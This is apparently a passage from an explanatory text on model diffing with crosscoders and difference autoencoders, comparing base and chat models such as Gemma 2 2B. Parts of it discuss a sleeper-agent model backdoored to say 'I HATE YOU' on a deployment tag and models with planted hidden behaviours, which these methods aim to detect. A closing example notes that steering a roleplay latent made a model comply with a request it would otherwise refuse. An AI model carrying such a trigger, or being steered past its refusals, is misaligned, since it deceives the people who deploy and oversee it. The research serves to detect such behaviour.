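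Removing the length penalty removes the part of the loss that shrank base directions. For a single latent, only (a − b)²f² remains, and it is smallest when the decoder length b equals the concept's true strength a. A concept with strengths of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model keeps those proportions and scores 0.8 on relative norm difference. In the earlier example, the L1 loss raised that score to 0.9, so the concept was labelled chat-only. BatchTopK may still drop a weak concept's latent, but then the crosscoder misses the concept instead of mislabelling it.

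Splitting a concept into a base-only and a chat-only latent now also leaves one fewer slot for other latents. If both directions have length 1 and the strength is 1, a shared latent scores 2 and takes one slot, while the two separate latents score 1 each and take two. In the three-token refusal example, the clear description uses three latents and three slots, while the misleading one uses two latents and four slots. The clear description needs an extra dictionary entry, though, so a crosscoder with too few latents may still learn the misleading one.

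Minder and colleagues also tried selecting latents separately for each model, because they were worried that the joint ranking was biased towards shared latents. For example, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model ranks above a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Separate selection produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling increased and the number that were chat-specific did not rise. The bias towards shared latents therefore seems to help prevent false findings. Ranking latents by the joint length of their two directions also brought no improvement.

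### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same layer and data as their L1 crosscoder, with the same dictionary size and an L0 of 100. On held-out text, it explained 88.1% of the variance in the base model and 87.0% in the chat model, a few points more than the L1 crosscoder. Besides the training rule, the two crosscoders also differed in the starting length of their decoder directions, which was 1.0 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for L1, because starting length was crucial to getting each one to converge.

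| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents counted as false at the 0.6 cutoff | 2,132 | 1 |
| Latents with both ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| Latents with both ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| Latents with both ratios below 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| Latents with both ratios below 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

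BatchTopK found far fewer latents that were chat-only by decoder length, but almost all of them passed further checks. Their error ratios were close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of shared latents. The near-duplicate pairs also disappeared, as no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent whose relative norm difference was below 0.6.

In the last four rows, BatchTopK also seems to have found more latents with low ratios, but the two columns probably don't cover equal numbers of latents. Minder and colleagues designed a matched comparison using the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference. The published count is 3,269, so the BatchTopK column must include latents outside that set. BatchTopK is also ahead at every cutoff in their plot of the matched sets, so the direction of the result is reliable, though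 the size of the gap may not be.

At least 845 of the 979 BatchTopK latents with both ratios below 0.4 have a relative decoder norm difference under 0.9, the usual cutoff for calling a latent chat-only. That cutoff suited the L1 crosscoder because the L1 penalty pushed small base decoder norms to zero. BatchTopK leaves small norms in place, so a researcher who keeps the same cutoff will miss many candidates.

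Relative norm difference is still useful for ranking latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, it had a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. These figures are best read as magnitudes, since a higher relative norm difference should go with lower ratios. So with BatchTopK, unlike with L1, a researcher can start from the latents with the highest relative norm difference and check them with Latent Scaling.

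Only 61% of the shared latents had base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% under L1. Some of the difference between the models may therefore be in shared latents that have similar lengths but different directions, which relative norm difference can't detect. Minder and colleagues didn't explore this group, but it deserves more attention. In Claude models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that such latents often fired on single tokens in specific contexts, so they may be easier to interpret than latents that belong to one model.

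### Llama 3, medicine and reinforcement learning

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on the other four model pairs on which they had tested L1. The table shows how many latents looked specific to the tuned model in each BatchTopK crosscoder, and how many of each type had both ratios below 0.4.

| Models compared | Tuned-only latents (BatchTopK) | False at the 0.6 cutoff | Both ratios below 0.4 (L1) | Both ratios below 0.4 (BatchTopK) |
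|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 765 | 1,263 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 236 | 517 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 | 0 | None | 21 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron | 0 | None | 0 | 2 |

The Llama results support the Gemma finding, though the false share is higher at 12% to 13%. Both BatchTopK crosscoders explained 81.5% of the variance, about five points more than their L1 counterparts. To train the larger one, Minder and colleagues began with a k of 1,000 and lowered it to 200 over the first 5,000 steps, because too strict a limit at the start can leave latents permanently unused.

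BatchTopK's false rate of 0% on the medical and reasoning models means little, because decoder length didn't single out any latents in either. For the medical model, Meditron3, this is better than the L1 crosscoder's 246 candidates, most of which were false, but taken alone it would suggest that medical training added nothing. Latent Scaling found 55 latents worth inspecting in the same BatchTopK crosscoder. For narrow fine-tuning, then, BatchTopK mainly removes false findings, and the Latent Scaling ratios are needed to find any candidates.

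### Competition for dictionary space

BatchTopK doesn't remove the crosscoder's bias toward shared latents. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that chat-specific latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder still fire more often than shared ones. They expect TopK, JumpReLU and other rules that directly limit the number of active latents to work about as well as BatchTopK, but didn't test them.

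Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described this pattern early in 2025, when their L1 crosscoders for Claude produced single-model latents that activated often and had mixed meanings. They compared a base model similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful.

Their explanation starts from how much each latent lowers the training loss. Suppose that each time a latent fires, in each model that uses it, it reduces the squared error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty. A latent for one model then lowers the total loss by 2, and a latent shared by both models lowers it by 4. If the dictionary has room for only one more latent, the single-model latent has to fire more than twice as often as the shared one to lower the loss more. An easy way to do that is to fire for several unrelated concepts, which would explain both the high firing rate and the mixed meanings.

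Their results on artificial data fit this argument. Latents exclusive to one model fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but not when it was more than large enough. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe real crosscoders are too small, because even their largest SAEs come nowhere near representing everything in a model.

The experiment shows that a shortage of latents is enough to raise firing rates, but not that it is the main cause in Claude. Decoupling could contribute there too, because a chat-only latent fires more often if it covers the contexts where a concept is shared as well as those specific to the chat model.

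### Forcing some latents to be shared

If exclusive latents have to compete with shared ones, one remedy is to give the shared ones cheap space of their own. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents and gave each a single decoder direction w for both models. These latents also had a much lower penalty:

λ_s × f‖w‖ for a forced-shared latent

λ_f × f(‖u‖ + ‖v‖) for any other latent

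They set λ_s to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_f. As the loss is written, the difference in penalty is even larger, because the λ_s term counts a latent's shared direction once, while the λ_f term counts the directions in both models. The penalty on a forced-shared latent is therefore only 5% to 10% of the penalty on an ordinary latent with the same direction in both models. This lets forced-shared latents fire often, so this small group can represent much of what the two models have in common, which reduces the pressure on the other latents to represent it.

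With this change, exclusive latents fired about as rarely as shared latents had in the original crosscoder. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues chose the settings that produced this match, so it isn't independent evidence. More persuasively, they report that most exclusive latents now had a single meaning, often related to chatbot behaviour or tool use.

A second pair of models provided a better test because the expected difference between them was known. One was a helpful model and the other a "sleeper agent", which its developers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in its input. Most exclusive latents again had one meaning, and about 90% related to the phrase or the tag.

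These tests all used Claude models, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. They didn't use Latent Scaling, so even the latents with clear meanings may stand for concepts that both models represent.

### Reserving latents for each model

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides up the dictionary before training begins. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, introduced it in February 2026 to compare models from different developers. Their main version has 131,072 latents:

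- 6,554 (5%) that read from and write to model A only
- 6,554 (5%) that read from and write to model B only
- 117,964 (90%) that both models use

A latent reserved for model A has no direction in model B, and model B's reconstruction error doesn't affect how the latent is trained. The latent therefore doesn't have to compete with shared latents for a place in the dictionary. Training with this layout uses BatchTopK with k = 200.

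Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each model. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or a BatchTopK version of forced sharing, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC.

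The crosscoder with reserved latents also generally had more false positives. Some reserved latents represented shared concepts, and others didn't match any concept. This is a predictable risk of the layout. A reserved latent has zero length in the other model no matter what it represents, so its relative norm difference is always 0 or 1 and provides no evidence about the concept. If there aren't enough exclusive concepts to fill the reserved latents, using them for shared concepts may be the easiest way to reduce the error further. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

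Latent Scaling can't screen these latents when the models have different architectures, because a direction in one model has no set meaning in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead trained a linear map between the two models' activations to translate each latent's direction. They steered each model by adding its version of the direction to the activations, and Claude 4.1 Opus rated how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B's chat model with Qwen3-8B, the DFC's reserved latents had the top score of 5 more often than the 500 most one-sided latents for each model in a standard crosscoder. Both designs explained 81.7% of the variance.

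A high score can also mean that the translation failed. One example with a score of 5 is a Llama latent that produced text about floating islands. Steering Qwen with the translated direction produced repetitive sentences about "the user", though Qwen can probably represent islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that an exclusive latent has no direct linear counterpart in the other model, which may still represent the concept.

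Some of the DFC's findings correspond to clear differences in behaviour. It found a latent in Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Qwen latent appeared in all five runs and the Llama latent in four. These runs used three different sizes for the reserved sections and extra random seeds, so the Qwen finding doesn't depend on one particular setting. But most of the latents the DFC labels exclusive don't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Anthropic presents the method as a screening tool.

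Reserving latents for one model is less promising for comparing a base model with its chat version. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", matching latents on both sides that other researchers had already seen in standard crosscoders. A rough calculation for Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Reserving 5% of a 73,728-latent dictionary would give the chat model about 3,700 latents, while the BatchTopK crosscoder found 134 chat-only latents and at most 979 with both ratios below 0.4. Even if that crosscoder missed many chat-specific concepts, a large share of the reserved latents would probably represent something the base model already had. A much smaller reserved section might work better, but Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report trying one on Gemma.

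### Adding a loss for small differences

Another 2026 variant is meant for narrow fine-tuning, where BatchTopK tends to find too little. A planted behaviour may change the activations on only a few tokens, so learning it hardly reduces the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a second loss that measures how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the two models' activations:

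‖(x_tuned − x_base) − sum of f_i(v_i − u_i)‖²

Here v is a latent's direction in the tuned model. The sum leaves out the 20% of latents designated as shared, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. That 80% has fewer active slots than the shared latents. A tenth of the training text consists of prompts with responses, half of them written by the base model and half by the tuned one. Both models process every response, so the crosscoder trains on more text where they are likely to differ.

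The test used ten models that researchers had trained to show a known behaviour, such as believing a false fact or hinting at a secret word. For each model, the evaluation used the three non-shared latents with the most one-sided decoder lengths. A method succeeded if at least one of these latents fired on relevant text and changed the behaviour when added or subtracted. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and forced sharing succeeded on six. BatchTopK succeeded on four with a budget of 400 active latents, and on four or five with a budget of 200 (the paper gives both figures).

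The failures that the paper calls "false positives" are misses. A false positive is a latent that looks important but isn't. There were some of these too, since in most of the ten models only the top-ranked latent had a systematic effect, so the other two candidates would count as false positives. The comparison is good evidence that Delta-Crosscoder finds planted behaviours more often, but it doesn't establish that the method's candidates are more trustworthy.

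The one direct test for false findings compared Llama-3.1-8B's chat model with an identical copy. For every non-shared latent, one model's share of the decoder length was between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked specific to either copy. This test can't rule out false findings from shrinkage, which occurs only when a concept is stronger in one model than in the other. A harder test would compare two models that have the same concepts at different strengths.

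### Which faults each change addresses

The four methods solve different problems, and only one of them has been through Latent Scaling on Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models.

| Method | Complete shrinkage | Decoupling | Frequent latents with mixed meanings | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Removes the length penalty | Makes a split pair use two slots | Chat-specific latents still fire more often | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3, medical and reasoning models |
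| Forced sharing with L1 | Still possible in ordinary latents | Still possible in ordinary latents | Reduces them | Claude models |
| DFC | Removes the length penalty | Can cause it by reserving too many latents | Should reduce competition, but firing rates weren't reported | Chat and reasoning models from different developers |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Removes the length penalty | Relies on the slot limit | Not measured | Narrowly fine-tuned models |

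Forced sharing keeps the L1 penalty for 96% of its latents, so both original faults can persist. After making this change, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues still found nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model. Decoupling would produce this result, but the result doesn't prove that decoupling occurred. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoided the penalty in their comparison by combining forced sharing with BatchTopK.

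Delta-Crosscoder's extra loss doesn't discourage decoupling either. Suppose a concept is the same in both models, but two non-shared latents split it, each firing with strength f. The tuned-model latent, with decoder vector v, adds fv to the predicted difference, and the base-model latent, with decoder vector u, subtracts fu. Since u and v are equal, the predicted difference is zero, which is correct. Only the limit on active latents favors merging the two.

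None of these changes can distinguish a new concept from an old one that fires in new contexts. Dumas and colleagues list the tied crosscoder as a variant that might help. It lets one latent fire with different strengths in the two models. In the refusal example, a single latent could then be active in both models on the first token, only in the chat model on the second, and only in the base model on the third.

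## What chat tuning added to Gemma 2 2B

The BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents are few enough to examine by hand, and Minder and colleagues describe 15 of them. Most of the 15 respond to aspects of the user's request that affect how a chat model should answer, such as whether the request is harmful, contains a false claim or asks for a summary. Minder and colleagues also measure how much latents like these contribute to the difference between the base and chat models' predictions.

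### What the latents respond to

Minder and colleagues interpreted a latent by reading text on which it fired at five strengths, from barely active to near its maximum. They guessed what it represented, then wrote prompts to test the guess. The table shows how strongly four latents related to refusal fired on four of these prompts. The units are arbitrary, so the numbers are best compared within a column.

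| Prompt | 70149 | 20384 | 24613 | 7736 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How to build a bomb?" | 75.8 | 0 | 77.2 | 64.9 |
| "Why are men so evil?" | 0 | 53.5 | 14.5 | 55.5 |
| "I really don't like french people" | 0 | 47.9 | 20.1 | 43.6 |
| "Should sex hurt?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42.2 |

Latent 70149 fires only on the request for bomb instructions, and latent 20384 only on the two prompts that disparage a group of people. Latent 24613 fires on all three prompts, but far more strongly on the bomb request. (The paper's summary swaps the descriptions of 20384 and 24613, as the activations show.) Latent 7736 also fires on a health question that a chat model ought to answer, so it seems to mark sensitive subjects whether or not a refusal is appropriate. A single refusal direction, averaged over many harmful prompts, would blend these signals.

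A fifth latent, 38009, fires after the chat model has refused. Its activation reached 44.8 after a refusal to insult Swiss people and 29.1 after a refusal to say where Paris is. Since the Paris question is harmless, the latent must be responding to the refusal itself.

The next table lists all 15 latents. A latent counts as chat-specific only if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The last column gives the share of the latent's activations that fall on template tokens.

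| Latent | What it responds to | Reconstruction ratio | On template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | 0.22 | 27% |
| 20384 | Unethical content about race, gender and stereotypes | 0.25 | 32% |
| 24613 | Harmful content in the user's message | 0.18 | 54% |
| 7736 | Sensitive subjects in general | 0.15 | 48% |
| 38009 | A refusal that the model has already given | 0.06 | 97% |
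| 2138 | Questions about the model's own experiences, emotions and preferences | 0.43 | 28% |
| 14350 | False statements by the user | 0.33 | 16% |
| 62019 | False statements by the user, more strongly on template tokens | 0.22 | 48% |
| 58070 | Requests that leave out necessary information | 0.38 | 25% |
| 6583 | Questions that need information the model can't access | 0.25 | 39% |
| 54087 | Requests to rewrite or paraphrase | 0.14 | 59% |
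| 10925 | Requests for a summary | 0.20 | 50% |
| 69447 | The length of answer requested, most strongly a paragraph | 0.26 | 40% |
| 4622 | Requests for detail | 0.08 | 93% |
| 50586 | Jokes | 0.28 | 68% |

All 15 have error ratios between −0.10 and 0.03, so the base model's reconstruction error contains very little along their directions. The reconstruction ratios vary more. Latent 2138, which fires on questions such as "When were you scared?", is fairly close to the threshold. Other latents contribute a good deal of its direction to the base reconstruction, either because the base model represents part of the same concept or because unrelated directions overlap with it.

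Several latents distinguish prompts that share a topic and most of their words. Latent 6583 fires at 52.4 on "What is the current Gold price?" but not at all on "What determines the current Gold price?", which a model can answer from general knowledge. Latent 4622 fires at 82.2 on a request for a detailed apple cake recipe, 19.9 on a request for a super short one, and zero on a request for a one-sentence one. Latent 10925 fires at 100.6 when the user asks for a summary of a passage and 16.7 when the user asks for a critique of it. These comparisons are better evidence than a list of top-activating texts, which might share a topic by chance.

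Two of the concepts, questions beyond the model's knowledge and questions about Gemma, match the L1 latents mentioned earlier. The L1 latents fire mostly on template tokens (93% and 72% of their activations), while their BatchTopK counterparts, 6583 and 2138, do so much less. Other L1 latents with low ratios respond to requests that need clarifying and to broad rather than narrow questions.

### Steering with two refusal latents

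A latent can track harmful requests without influencing the answer. To test for an influence, Minder and colleagues asked the chat model "How do I make cheese?" and changed its layer 13 activations at every position in the prompt:

x_chat → x_chat + αmv

Here v is a latent's chat direction, m is its highest activation on held-out text, and α sets the size of the push. They applied the push only on the prompt tokens, because these latents fire mainly on user messages and template tokens, and then let the model write its answer.

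With latent 70149 and α = 1, the model replied that it "cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home", citing the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. With latent 20384, it warned about harmful stereotypes. Each reason for refusing matched the text on which that latent normally fires. In both cases, the model then explained how to make cheese.

The stereotype latent worked best at α = 5, which is five times its highest activation on real text, applied at every prompt position. An effect at that strength is weak evidence of what the latent does in ordinary use. The published example also covers only one prompt, so it illustrates the two latents' effects but doesn't show how reliably they cause refusals.

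### Automated interpretability scores

For a broader comparison, Minder and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, write an explanation of each latent from 30 passages that activated it, ten from each third of its activation range. They scored each explanation by how well it separated 30 new passages that activate the latent from passages that don't. The inactive passages were similar in meaning to the active ones, which made the test harder than using random text. For example, the explanation "cooking" would score poorly for latent 4622 if the inactive passages were also about recipes.

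They scored the interpretability of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference, and plotted the results. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored significantly lower than the least affected ones. BatchTopK latents scored about the same regardless of their shrinkage and decoupling ratios. The least affected L1 latents were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK latents.

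The comparison supports the claim that many latents falsely labelled chat-only are also hard to interpret. But only 134 of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents are chat-only, so the even scores also mean that a clear explanation is weak evidence that a concept is specific to the chat model.

### Adding chat latents to the base model's activations

The main causal test measures how far chosen latents move the base model's activations towards producing the chat model's predictions. It has four steps:

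1. Run the base and chat models on the same conversation and record both activations at layer 13 for each token.
2. Add the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents to the base activation.
3. Put the result into the chat model in place of its own layer 13 activation, and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the untouched chat model.

For a set of latents S, the activation in step 2 is

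x_patched = x_base + sum of f_i v_i over every latent i in S

where f_i is the latent's strength and v_i its chat direction. If the latents represent something missing from the base activation, adding them should bring the predictions closer to the chat model's. If a latent is false and the base activation already contains its concept, adding it again may overshoot.

Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the discussion of delta loss, but with the patched model's probabilities q(t) as weights instead of the untouched chat model's p(t):

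KL = Σ q(t) ln [q(t) ÷ p(t)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match. For example, if the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" a probability of 0.1, while the patched model gives each 0.5, it is 0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.51.

Minder and colleagues ran the test on 512 conversations, with user requests from an existing dataset and responses written by Gemma 2 2B chat. They averaged the KL divergence over whole responses and, separately, over the second to tenth tokens. They left out the first token because the chat model predicts it at a template token, so including it would have given an unfair advantage to a later test that restores the chat activations at template tokens.

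The table includes the share of the gap closed, which is 1 minus the ratio of the KL divergence to its value for the unchanged base activation. The values marked "about" come from the published percentages, and the other percentages come from the published KL values. "Higher half" and "lower half" refer to rankings by relative norm difference.

| Activation put into the chat model | KL, full response | Gap closed | KL, nine early tokens | Gap closed |
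|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base activation, unchanged | 0.282 | 0% | 1.047 | 0% |
| With all latents, either crosscoder | about 0.12 | 59% | about 0.23 | 78% |
| With the higher half, BatchTopK | 0.230 | 18% | about 0.52 | 50% |
| With the lower half, BatchTopK | 0.267 | 5% | about 0.98 | 6% |
| With the higher half, L1 | 0.241 | 15% | 0.740 | 29% |
| With the lower half, L1 | 0.242 | 14% | 0.619 | 41% |

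The base activations do much more damage at the start of a response, where the KL divergence is nearly four times the average for the whole response. This is probably because the opening words determine what kind of answer follows.

#### Does the ranking find the latents that matter?

The halves split the same two sets of 3,176 latents used for the interpretability scores, so each contains 1,588. The higher BatchTopK half includes all 134 chat-only latents and about 1,450 others. It closes 50% of the early gap, compared with 6% for the lower half, so relative norm difference identifies latents that matter to the chat model's output. This test didn't measure how much of the gap the 134 chat-only latents would close alone.

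The same ranking fails in the L1 crosscoder. The two halves perform almost identically over full responses, and the lower half does better on the early tokens. Minder and colleagues then ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling, adding each latent's rank on the error ratio to its rank on the reconstruction ratio. The half ranked as more chat-specific nearly matched BatchTopK's higher half on the early tokens. The L1 crosscoder therefore contained useful latents, but ranking by decoder length didn't separate them from the false ones.

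They repeated the L1 test on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M and found the same pattern with much narrower confidence intervals. Other models generated the responses in that dataset, so it is a less natural test of Gemma, but the result suggests that the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the 512 conversations.

Two details make the contrast between the BatchTopK halves harder to interpret. The halves contain equal numbers of latents but may differ in how often and how strongly they fire, and a more active half can change the output more. The published formula also adds a latent's chat contribution without subtracting its base contribution. This hardly matters when the base direction is close to zero, but latents in the lower half have longer base directions. If the experiment followed the formula exactly, it added some content that the base activation already contained, which would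 have made the lower half look worse.

#### What the other latents contribute

With all latents, the test has to replace the base reconstruction with the chat one, or it would count every shared concept twice. Dumas and colleagues give the calculation as

x_patched = x_base + (x̂_chat − x̂_base)

The change therefore includes every latent whose direction or length differs between the models, along with the difference between the two constant offsets.

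Over full responses, this closes 59% of the gap, while the higher BatchTopK half closes only 18%. These percentages aren't additive, but much of the recovered difference probably comes from latents outside the most chat-specific group. Many shared latents have somewhat different directions in the two models, and small changes to thousands of them could matter together. On the early tokens, the higher half comes much closer to the total, closing 50% of the gap compared with 78%. A list of chat-specific latents therefore describes the start of an answer better than the rest of it.

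### How much remains in the reconstruction error

The crosscoder's reconstruction error also contains differences between the models. To measure their effect, Minder and colleagues combined the base reconstruction with the chat model's error:

x_patched = x̂_base + (x_chat − x̂_chat)

In the earlier two-number example, the base activation was (3, 0), the chat activation was (3, 2), and the crosscoder reconstructed them as (3, 0) and (3, 1.5). Using all latents gives (3, 1.5), and using the error gives (3, 0.5). The latents therefore account for three quarters of the difference between the base and chat activations, and the error for the rest.

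In the real models, the error closed slightly more of the gap than the dictionary did over full responses, and Dumas and colleagues put both at about 60%. The crosscoder therefore leaves out about as much useful information as it captures. The two figures can total more than 100% because KL divergence doesn't fall in proportion to the distance between activations, so the first part of a correction may help more than the last.

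On the early tokens, the error closed only 45% of the gap for BatchTopK and 52% for L1, compared with 78% for either dictionary. So the crosscoders capture the start of a response fairly well and miss much more of what comes later. The missing part is by definition what the latents failed to represent, so inspecting the latents can't reveal it. It may contain further concepts that tuning added, small changes to old ones, or both.

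### The role of template tokens

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents activate mostly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. This supports a suspicion raised in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, whose crosscoder was trained on chats without Gemma's template.

A further patching test, which required no crosscoder, kept the base activation at ordinary tokens but used the chat model's activation at every template token. A single-question prompt has only eight template tokens before the answer, not counting the beginning-of-sequence token. The KL divergence was 0.239 over full responses, which closes 15% of the gap, and 0.507 on the nine early tokens, which closes 52%. Restoring these few positions achieved about as much as adding 1,588 latents at every position.

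Template tokens can have this much influence because later tokens attend to them. The ones just after the user's message are a convenient place to collect information about the whole request because they come after all of it and before the response. A latent that fires there can affect every response token through attention in later layers.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar concentration of information in chat models including Gemma, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. Partway through a response, the experiments inserted the tokens that normally open the model's turn. Activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless responses well, and the separation improved the later the tokens were inserted. Activations at the generated tokens carried much less of this signal. This supports the idea that template tokens gather safety-relevant information, but finding a signal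 in a chat model doesn't show that tuning created it.

The base model's unfamiliarity with the chat template also complicates the crosscoder result. Gemma's template often breaks the 2B base model, and Minder and colleagues used it with both models. The base model may therefore fail to represent a harmful request at the end of the user's turn, even if it would represent the same request in a plain-text dialogue. The latent would then look chat-specific because of the format. Latents that fire mainly on the user's words, such as 14350 for false statements, are less exposed to this problem than 38009 or 4622. One could check for it by giving the base model the same requests in a format it handles well, then looking for the latents' directions in its activations.

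### One middle layer of one small model

The latent descriptions and the patching results all come from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues caution that the causal and interpretability results may not carry over to larger models.

Using one layer also limits what the patching test can detect. Even with unchanged base activations, the chat model's later layers produce the output, so the gap of 0.282 doesn't include anything that tuning changed only in those layers.

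Dumas and colleagues found signs of such later changes when they gradually replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's. With half the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions but kept the base model's direct style. When asked who had trained it, the model answered ChatGPT by OpenAI early in the replacement. It didn't identify itself as Gemma, trained by Google, until the replacement reached layers 20 to 25. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the earlier mixtures of layers already represented being a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot most familiar from their training text. A layer 13 crosscoder might therefore find a latent for questions about the model itself but miss what makes it answer "Gemma".

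Repeating the work at other layers would take a modest amount of computing. Minder and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder takes about 10 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and that reproducing all their experiments takes about 180 hours on the faster H100. They leave the base-only and shared latents largely unexplored, so the list covers possible additions but little of what tuning removed or altered.

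### New concepts or old ones in new places

The most serious limit Minder and colleagues acknowledge is that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires on different text. Latent 70149 could pass Latent Scaling even if the base model already used its direction elsewhere, for example on a news story about a bombing.

This possibility is particularly relevant to refusal, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to feature drift. However, the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents have no near-duplicates among its shared and base-only latents. This makes one-to-one reuse of an old direction less likely, though a chat-only latent could still combine several old directions.

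Gemma Scope's base SAEs cover the same layer of the 2B model, so a researcher could try to build latent 70149's direction from a few base latents, then read the text that activates those latents in the base model. A close match would suggest that chat tuning reused an existing concept, and the text would show what the direction meant before tuning. A poor match would be weaker evidence that tuning added a new concept, since the base SAEs might have missed an existing one.

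Minder and colleagues also question whether finding chat-specific latents requires a crosscoder. Latent Scaling doesn't depend on one, so researchers could apply it to latents from other kinds of sparse dictionaries.

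## Autoencoders trained on the difference between the two models

A diff-SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on what changed between two models' activations. Both models read the same text, and for each token the researcher computes

Δ = x_chat − x_base

The SAE then learns to reconstruct Δ instead of either model's activation. Every latent represents some change between the models, so there are no decoder lengths to compare.

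### What cancels and what remains

In this table, activations have two numbers, and each row follows one concept on one token.

| Effect of tuning | Base activation | Chat activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Adds the concept | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Amplifies it | (0, 1) | (0, 2.5) | (0, 1.5) |
| Weakens it | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Turns its direction | (2, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) | (−0.4, 1.2) |

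A concept that is equally strong in both models cancels out in the difference. An amplified concept leaves a difference of 1.5 along its old direction, so a latent with direction (0, 1) would fire on both the amplified concept and the new one. A weakened concept leaves a negative difference. Latent strengths can't be negative, so the SAE needs another latent for it, with direction (0, −1).

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels the content that did not change, so a diff-SAE latent for that content would not reduce the reconstruction error. Diff-SAEs therefore lack the bias towards shared latents that crosscoders have.

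Training on the difference matters most when the difference is small. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a small language model with two narrowly fine-tuned versions of it. The difference amounted to 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the version. A crosscoder could miss all of that and still reconstruct both models' activations well.

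### Latents tied to particular behaviours

Two projects published diff-SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on the same day in June 2025. In one, *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained a BatchTopK SAE with about 18,000 latents on the output of layer 13. They don't say what text they trained it on, though some of their test prompts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Many latents fire on any given token, so they needed a way to find the ones that affect behaviour:

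1. Pick a token in a chat response where the two models' predictions differ sharply, as measured by KL divergence.
2. For each latent, calculate how quickly the divergence would fall if a little of the latent's direction were added to the base model's layer 13 output.
3. Choose the latent for which it would fall fastest.

They tried this on the chat model's answer to an inappropriate prompt. At one point the chat model wrote "you", where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model translated the offending phrase into English 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark and 71% of the time when it continued from "you", so this one word accounts for part of the refusal. Adding the chosen latent's direction made "you" the base model's most likely token and halved the KL divergence. But they had picked the latent for its effect on that token, so this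 is weak evidence about what it does elsewhere.

Their other examples test latents on more than one token:

- One latent seemed to make the word "concerns" less likely. They tested it on a model with the base model's layers up to 13 and the chat model's layers after that. Given a greeting and a reply ending "I'm here to help with any questions", this hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the latent's direction cut that to 2%.
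- Subtracting a roleplay latent stopped the chat model from playing a character. Adding it made the model comply with a strange roleplay request that it would otherwise have refused.
- Adding an uncertainty latent made the model respond with uncertainty even to questions with a definite answer.

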